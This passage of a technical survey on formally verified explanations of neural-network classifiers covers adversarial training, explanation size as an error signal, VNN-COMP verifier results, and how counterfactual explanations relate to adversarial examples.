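Wu and colleagues measured the effect of robust training on a fully connected network with 20 ReLUs for handwritten digits. They trained one copy normally. For the other, after each pass through the training data, they replaced half the images with adversarial examples found by projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in small steps to increase the network's error. The second network's accuracy was slightly lower, 92.85% against 93.76%. On test images altered to fool a third network, the second network's accuracy was 82.66%, compared with 23.66% for the first.

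They then computed explanations with VeriX+ at a radius of 5%, using 300 images for each entry below. The pixel counts are averages that exclude images with an empty explanation, on which the network is ε-robust.

| Test images | Prediction | Robust, ordinary training | Pixels, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training | Pixels, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | correct | 4% | 177 | 52.3% | 128 |
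| Original | wrong | 0.3% | 399 | 2% | 311 |
| Altered | correct | 0% | 466 | 6.7% | 299 |
| Altered | wrong | 0% | 562 | 0.3% | 536 |

Adversarial training made the explanations smaller in every row. For correct predictions on original images, the reduction was 28%, but this figure excludes more than half of the second network's images. Counting empty explanations as zero pixels gives averages of 170 and 61, a reduction of 64%.

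Wu and colleagues think the difference arises because adversarial training teaches the network which pixels hold the key information, so it needs fewer of them. The sizes alone cannot establish this, because a larger margin can also shrink an explanation. In the earlier example of an image with 784 equally weighted pixels, raising the margin from 7.84 to 11.76 halves the ε-AXp at ε = 0.02 from 392 pixels to 196, even though the weights stay the same.

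There is separate evidence that robust training can change what a network relies on. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that people often find the features image classifiers learn from adversarial training easier to interpret. This pattern does not hold for other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful to the model. The digit experiment compares only one pair of very small networks, so the reduction in size may not be general.

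### Explanation size as a warning sign

In the same table, wrong predictions have much larger explanations than correct ones, which suggests using explanation size to flag errors. The usual signal is the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Wu and colleagues compared the two signals on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same numbers for traffic signs. They describe size as competitive with confidence when each is used alone.

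Wu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on confidence and explanation size together, using 700 of the 1,000 predictions, and tested them on the other 300. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each prediction according to the most similar training cases, was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. A support vector machine reached 83% and 75%. Guessing would give about 50%. But they report no classifier trained on confidence alone, so we cannot tell how much of this accuracy comes from explanation size.

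Having equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose 6% of predictions are wrong, as for the ordinary digit network, and a detector identifies 82% of the wrong predictions and 82% of the correct ones. More than three quarters of its warnings would then be about correct predictions.

For some classifiers, the size of a minimum ε-AXp adds no information beyond the confidence. With two classes, a linear score and features that can take any value, both the confidence and the size at a fixed radius and norm usually depend only on the margin. Two inputs in the same class with equal confidence therefore have minimum explanations of equal size. In a neural network, the output can fall faster around one input than around another, so size could add information, but the experiment does not measure how much.

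Explanation size also seems to reflect how close an input is to a change of class, whether or not the prediction is right. For the ordinary network, explanations averaged 466 pixels for altered images it classified correctly and 399 pixels for original images it misclassified. A size threshold chosen on original images would probably flag many correct predictions on altered images as errors.

A second application was to detect images of a kind that the network was not trained on. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional digit network 300 digits, 300 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the colour images and converting them to grey. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random photograph or sign has a larger explanation than a random digit. The AUROC was 93% for photographs and 98% for signs, both higher than when they used confidence instead of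 explanation size. This is the better evidence that explanation size can provide information that confidence does not.

However, part of the difference may come from the black backgrounds of digit images, since an attacker can only brighten a black pixel but can brighten or darken a grey one. If VeriX+ keeps pixel values within their permitted range during its checks, as it can when ranking pixels, photographs would tend to have larger explanations for this reason alone. Counting black pixels might then separate digits from photographs just as well. A harder test would use handwritten letters on a black background.

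Cost matters too. The confidence comes with the prediction, whereas an explanation takes many verifier queries.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) similarly reports that larger explanations often went with wrong predictions in networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. Its explanations fix components of the network's internal representation instead of pixels. The paper suggests that explanation size could measure the model's uncertainty. The link between size and error therefore does not seem specific to pixels, but the correlations do not show what information size adds beyond the model's confidence.

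### Robustness at one input and at every input

In the sensor example, the sensors that needed protection depended on the reading, and for some readings every sensor needed it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (December 2023) uses the existence of such inputs to argue, much more broadly, that attempts to establish the robustness of classifiers are misguided and that robustness tools are valuable mainly for computing explanations.

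The argument starts from global robustness, which requires that

for all inputs v and x, if ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = κ(v).

No classifier with real-valued features and at least two classes meets this condition, however small ε is. On the straight line between two inputs in different classes, the class has to change somewhere, and every ball around the point where it first changes contains inputs from different classes. The proof requires every point on the line to be a possible input, which is true if each feature can take any value in some interval.

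In the running example, (1, 2, 2) is such a point. Its score is 0, so the smallest drop in x₁ or rise in x₂ or x₃ changes the class. At every radius, its only ε-AXp is {1, 2, 3}. The paper uses the same reasoning to show that every classifier of this kind has inputs whose ε-AXps are never empty.

The paper trains a linear classifier on five values of a single feature: 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The class changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training value, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. Someone who tested only the training values would find the classifier robust at all of them for any radius below that distance, even though it is not robust at 0.6946 for any radius. The paper concludes that certifying robustness from sampled inputs is an error, and that competition results which declare a network robust are necessarily incorrect.

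That conclusion goes too far. The five results are correct for their five inputs, and a boundary elsewhere does not make them false. The only error is generalizing from these inputs to all inputs, as the paper says more carefully in another passage. The stronger claim would also undermine the paper's recommendation to use verifiers, because every ε-AXp depends on a proof about one region around one input.

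The objection to certification has a similar weakness. The paper quotes a 2019 definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, under which a certifiably robust classifier offers a guarantee for "some set around" any input. The paper treats this as equivalent to global robustness with one fixed ε. But this set can differ between inputs, so a method may certify a large radius at one input and a tiny one at another. The objection then applies only to inputs exactly on a boundary, where no positive radius can be certified.

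The paper considers the reply that only inputs from a realistic distribution matter. It argues that researchers must infer this distribution from a tiny part of the input space, and that unlikely inputs remain possible. Both points are reasonable, and they limit what researchers can conclude from a sample. With 10,000 randomly drawn test images, researchers can estimate the share of images from the same source on which a network is provably robust to within about one percentage point. The estimate gives no guarantee for images from a different source or for inputs an attacker chooses freely.

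The paper's experiment used 13 binarized networks, whose internal values are restricted to a few levels, with digits and photographs as inputs. A solver searched for two inputs one step apart that the network put in different classes. It found a pair for every network under both ℓ0 and ℓ∞, as the theorem had already guaranteed. Most searches took a few seconds, and the slowest took 158 seconds. Several of the networks seem, from their names, to have been trained adversarially, but the test could not distinguish them from the others.

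One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let the classifier leave some inputs unclassified. In the one-feature example, suppose it assigns no class between 0.6446 and 0.7446. Any input it puts in class 0 is then more than 0.1 away from any input it puts in class 1. But it no longer classifies 0.7, which is one of its training values.

A guarantee can also cover a whole input space if it does not require the class to stay constant. The VNN-COMP 2026 tests include control systems with two to six state variables, where a verifier has to show that two safety conditions hold in every state within given bounds. The tests on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks also cover fixed regions instead of sampled inputs. The paper's criticism of sampling therefore applies to the competition's image tests but not to all the others.

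### What better verifiers bring to explanations

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its results matter for explanations because the algorithms that compute them can use any verifier that lets them fix features. For example, De Palma and colleagues built FaVeX on an implementation of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams the year before. The main track grew from 16 groups of tests to 24, so the totals for the two years do not measure how much the verifiers improved. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

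| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck, which placed second, is a new verifier that its team wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple is deliberately basic: it runs an attack, then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor. A program needs a proof to free a feature, so a basic verifier would tend to leave far too many features in an ε-AXp.

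The high success rate of the best verifiers does not carry over directly to computing explanations. As a program frees features, it approaches the point where freeing one more would allow an attack, so many of its queries concern regions that are only just safe or only just unsafe, which are usually the hardest to decide.

Even ordinary robustness queries can be too hard for a verifier on networks trained to be robust. For a new group of tests, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It could not decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The table shows two of the networks, both for CIFAR-10 photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, so each of these images has an empty ε-AXp.

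| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but the undecided images could reverse the order. If each network were robust on all of its undecided images, the figures would be 72.6% for CNN-7 and 74.6% for the wider one.

The competition also subtracts the time a verifier takes to start, which is 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. If an explanation program restarted it for each of the 784 queries about a digit, startup alone would take 73 minutes, so the program has to keep the verifier running between queries. Ladner and colleagues suggest a batch-processing mode for future competitions, which would be closer to how explanation programs work.

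Although the numbers in the table are small, verifier errors matter for explanations because one explanation can depend on hundreds of answers. A false proof can leave the explanation insufficient, but a single query to a different verifier can check the final set. Ladner and colleagues also name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that others can check. A user could then confirm that an ε-AXp is sufficient without trusting any verifier.

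## When does an adversarial example fail to explain?

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) describes a bank whose loan classifier uses an applicant's salary and number of pets. In the bank's records, people with more pets were more likely to repay, so the classifier counts pets in an applicant's favour. It rejects a man with one pet and a salary of €28,000, but it would approve him if he earned €1,000 more or had two more pets.

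Both {salary} and {pets} are CXps, and the definition does not rank them. Unlike {salary}, {pets} sounds like a way to cheat rather than an explanation, since the applicant can add two pets to the form without owning any.

### Counterfactuals and attacks

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes an input as close as possible to the original that would have received a different decision. Freiesleben points out that programs can find counterfactuals and adversarial examples by solving the same problem:

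minimise d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where d is the distance between the original input x and the new one x′, d′ measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared specific methods on a linear score. In the three-feature example, where the score is 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, the DeepFool attack moves from (1, 1, 1), which scores 2, to the nearest point that scores 0, about (0.56, 1.11, 1.11). Wachter's method approaches the same point as its weight on distance approaches zero. The paper claims that the two match exactly at a particular non-zero weight, but its formula for that weight lowers the score by 1.89, too little to change the class.

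Freiesleben nevertheless argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits never makes a mistake. Given a 3, a program might find a similar-looking 9. The 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly.

His second difference, which he considers minor, is that a counterfactual has to be as near the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be near it. Otherwise the counterfactual might also change the applicant's gender, for example, and the applicant would think that gender mattered when it had no effect on the decision. He does not accept purpose as part of the definition, since an attacker may want realistic inputs and a customer may want to know how to get round the system.

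The table compares his two definitions with the conditions on a witness for an ε-CXp.

| | Different class from v | Within distance ε | As close as possible | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben's counterfactual | required | not required | required | not required |
| Freiesleben's adversarial example | required | required | not required | required |
| Witness for an ε-CXp | required | required | not required | not required |

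The formal definition therefore does not depend on the true class. If the bank was wrong to reject an applicant, the witness may be an input that the classifier gets right. ε-CXps and adversarial examples are equivalent only if "adversarial example" is used in the broader sense that leaves out the last column.

The definition also does not require maximal closeness, but minimality prevents the mistake about gender. If the class still changes when gender stays the same, a smaller set without gender is enough, so gender cannot be in that CXp. But minimality does not limit how far the remaining features move.

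An explanation can still be useful when the class is wrong. The bank's engineers can learn from {pets} that their classifier relies on something an applicant can easily fake, which they would probably want to know.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and look for the difference between them in what the features mean. An applicant can understand that the bank would have approved the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, but a change in the redness of one pixel has no comparable meaning.

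Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples explain poorly because they usually spread tiny changes over many features. Browne and Swift reply by citing a study in which attacks that changed a single pixel succeeded on most of the images. Each of these attacks gives a CXp with one feature, the smallest possible size, but does not help anyone understand why the network classified the image as a building. This is a serious objection to relying on minimality.

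Freiesleben replies that researchers have also built attacks on tabular data with meaningful features, and that others have produced understandable counterfactuals for images. This shows that adversarial examples cannot be defined by whether their features are meaningful. Meaning may still matter for explanation, and his own example suggests that it does, since an attack that changes the number of pets is easy to understand.

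One remedy is to attack a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) take this approach in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, where they say that standard gradient-based methods tend to change images in ways people cannot see. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) also starts from adversarial attacks and uses them to produce changes that make sense to a viewer.

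We can define AXps and CXps over the components of such a representation, since the proofs work for any features, but someone still has to find out what the components mean. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation which says that the image would have been classified as a "car" if a unit inside the network that usually responds to hubcaps had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. They admit the example is contrived. In the research they reviewed, one unit responded to various sports balls, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

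### Inputs that never occur

*FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues) describes counterfactual explanations as adversarial examples with feasibility and plausibility constraints. Without these constraints, the witness for a contrastive explanation (CXp) may be an input that never occurs in practice.

Adversarial examples are especially likely to fail as explanations when the inputs are images. As Freiesleben explains, realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. A search for a nearby input in another class therefore often ends at an image unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Such an image may be the only evidence that changing a particular set of pixels can change the class.

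Izza and colleagues allow for a constraint C that an adversarial example has to satisfy. If we call an input that satisfies C "permitted", we can add the same condition to both kinds of explanation:

- X is a weak ε-AXp if every permitted input within distance ε that agrees with v on X has class c.
- Y is a weak ε-CXp if some permitted input within distance ε agrees with v outside Y and has a different class.

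A constraint on the inputs can only remove witnesses. Sufficient sets of features remain sufficient, while some sets that could change the class no longer can. A minimum ε-AXp therefore cannot become larger, and a minimum ε-CXp, if one still exists, cannot become smaller. The hitting set duality still holds, because freeing more features never excludes a permitted input.

Suppose the three features are again sensor readings, and sensors 2 and 3 measure the same temperature, so that x₂ = x₃ whenever both work. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45, the explanations at (1, 1, 1) are:

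| | No constraint | Only inputs with x₂ = x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| ε-CXps | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| ε-AXps | {1}, {2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |

With the constraint, freeing features 1 and 2 is no longer enough, because sensor 2 has to match sensor 3, which still reads 1, and changing feature 1 lowers the score by at most 1.8. All three readings have to change. Fixing sensor 2 now also fixes sensor 3, so {2} is sufficient by itself.

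This smaller explanation depends on the constraint being true. If sensor 3 develops a fault, the readings might be (0.55, 1, 1.45). Sensor 2 still reads 1, but the score is −0.25 and the class is 0. An explanation can fail if the constraint excludes inputs that do occur. If the constraint is too loose, the explanation still holds, but the AXp may include features it doesn't need. The constraint must also permit v. Otherwise, fixing every feature leaves no permitted input, so the set counts as sufficient without proving anything about the decision.

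The user has to supply the constraint, which is harder for some features than for others. Freiesleben's loan example includes three kinds of questionable input. A negative number of pets is meaningless, and a simple rule excludes it. Five million pets is meaningful but unrealistic, so someone has to choose a limit. A person with four pets and a salary of €29,000 may not appear in the training data but could easily exist, so the constraint should allow this input.

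Nobody can write a short formula for whether an image looks like a handwritten digit. One alternative is to search only the outputs of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic inputs. The explanation then covers only inputs that the generative model can produce, and the verifier has to analyse that model together with the network being explained.

Requiring examples to be realistic does not separate explanations from attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through a generative model. If the two use the same model and are allowed to change every feature, they solve the same problem. In experiments on data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, these two methods produced more similar results than the other pairs of methods did.

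Freiesleben suggests a causal definition instead, in which an adversarial example is a small change to features that have no causal influence on the true outcome but still affect the prediction. This would distinguish pets from salary, if pets really have no influence on repayment. But it requires at least a partial causal model, which is hard to obtain, and he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

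Sometimes we should not exclude unnatural inputs. Browne and Swift point out that adversarial images have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with poor cameras. Ruling out such images may be reasonable when we explain an ordinary decision, but it would be a mistake when we plan a defence against an attacker.

### Ranges instead of a radius

Even with meaningful features and realistic inputs, the radius may exclude the change a person wants to know about. If an ε-AXp covers changes in income of up to £1,000, an applicant cannot use it to learn what would happen with £15,000 more. We could increase the radius, but verification would usually take much longer.

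Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, take a different approach. They start with an ordinary AXp X, with no distance limit, and replace the fixed value of each feature j in X with a set of values Eⱼ that includes vⱼ. The result is an inflated explanation if

for every input x, if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for all j in X, then κ(x) = c,

and no Eⱼ can be made larger while the others stay the same. The features outside X can still take any value.

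Their example is a classifier that grades students from four marks out of 10. The final score is the larger of two numbers:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the mark for an optional project.

An overall score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project has an overall score of 8 and gets a B. The AXp is {quiz, project}, which means that any student with exactly 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project gets a B.

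The algorithm then extends the range for each feature in small steps, here 0.2, and checks after each step that the guarantee still holds. It finds that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 combined with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 leads to a B, which is much more informative than two exact marks.

The quiz range has to hold for every possible exam and homework mark, so its upper end is not the quiz mark at which this student would get an A. The exact limits when the project mark is 8 are as follows.

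| Quiz mark | Grade |
|---|---|
| below 6.67 | B, whatever the exam and homework marks |
| from 6.67 to just under 8.33 | B for this student, but A for some students with better homework |
| 8.33 or more | A for this student |

Inflation also improves the explanation of the three-feature classifier with no distance limit, where the only AXp is {1, 2, 3}. If we extend the range of feature 1 first, the inflated explanation is

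0.5 ≤ x₁ < 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 1.

If we begin with feature 2 and then extend feature 1, it is

1 ≤ x₁ < 2, x₂ ≤ 3 and x₃ ≤ 1.

Both are correct, but we cannot combine the widest range for each feature from the two, because at (0.5, 3, 1) the score is −2 and the class is 0. The order determines which feature can vary most, just as the traversal order determines which AXp the deletion algorithm returns.

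The user does not have to choose a norm or a radius, and each range is in the feature's own units. But the explanation still contains the same features. In the paper's tests on sonar data with 60 features, the average AXp included about 36, so a reader would have to take in about 36 ranges.

These tests used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 38 datasets. Inflating an explanation took about 7 seconds on average, and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. Trees compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so a program only has to check the intervals between them. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, so for an AXp of 200 pixels with 256 grey levels each, finding both ends of every range by repeated halving could take about 3,000 further queries. Each query would have to cover every possible value of the free pixels.

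A program could make this easier by looking for ranges inside an ℓ∞-ball, where the region remains a box that verifiers can handle. In the sensor example at ε = 1.5, {1, 2} is an ε-AXp, which fixes both sensors at their exact values. But if sensor 1 stays at 1, sensor 2 can rise to 1.5 and the class is still safe, so sensor 2 doesn't need to be fixed exactly. However, the ball may exclude the changes people ask about, which was the original problem.

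The paper also defines an inflated CXp, which adds a set of possible new values for each feature that changes. The definition requires only that some combination of these values change the class. For the student, {quiz} with the values from 6 to 10 meets this condition, although a quiz mark of 7 would not earn an A. The conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues are more useful for someone who wants to act on the explanation, because every input that meets a counterfactual's conditions has a different class.

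### Evidence from users

Explanations of image classifiers often contain hundreds of pixels. Even if each pixel is necessary to the proof, a person may not learn anything from the whole set.

Browne and Swift summarise Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, mention only a few of the causes and adapt the explanation to the listener. A CXp has the first feature, since it concerns a change to another class. It has the second only when it happens to be small, and its definition does not involve the listener.

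Freiesleben cites a review of psychological research by Byrne, who found that people imagining how things could have gone differently tend to change things that are recent, exceptional or under someone's control. The algorithms for CXps can accommodate some of these preferences through the traversal order. If an applicant wants an explanation that does not involve age, the program can try to fix age first. The resulting ε-CXp will then include age only if every ε-CXp does, and the proof is just as strong as with any other order.

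The choice matters because one decision can have dozens of CXps, as in the German credit data. Showing them all would overwhelm most applicants, and Freiesleben considers it an open question how many to show and which ones.

No published user study seems to test whether AXps or CXps, with or without a distance limit, help people understand a classifier or make better decisions. The closest substitute is research on counterfactuals in general. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how the type and presentation of counterfactuals affect lay users' understanding. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos) questions whether counterfactuals are the best way to tell people how to reverse a decision.

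Both papers deal with decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or give them credit, where each feature usually has a clear meaning. We can't infer from their findings whether a picture with 200 highlighted pixels is helpful. Such a picture could even mislead, because if the pixels happen to trace a digit's outline, a viewer may conclude that the network relies on that outline, even though a different traversal order might return a set with no recognisable shape.

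A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to design. Participants could see an explanation and then predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs, some covered by the guarantee and some not. The results would show whether the explanation helps them predict and whether they notice where it stops applying.

### What the proof leaves to judgement

Once someone has chosen the features, norm, radius and any constraint, a complete verifier can establish whether a set of features is an ε-AXp or an ε-CXp. The proof covers only how the classifier responds to inputs in the region those choices define, so it does not show that the region includes the cases a user cares about or that the classifier's decision is right.

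Freiesleben also distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the process in which people use it. In another version of his loan example, a woman learns that the bank would have accepted her if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. This is true of the classifier the bank used when she applied. But raising her salary and paying off the loan might take five years. By then she will be older, which may count against her, and the bank may be using a different classifier.

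The same gap affects attacks, since an image that provably changes the predicted class as a file may not do so once printed and photographed. The paper, the lighting and the camera all alter the pixel values that reach the network. A verifier can cover these alterations only if someone defines the region it searches to include them.

For the man with one pet, the proofs for {salary} and {pets} are equally strong. To choose between advising him to earn more and no longer using pets to assess applicants, the bank needs to know what makes people repay their loans, which it can't learn from the classifier.
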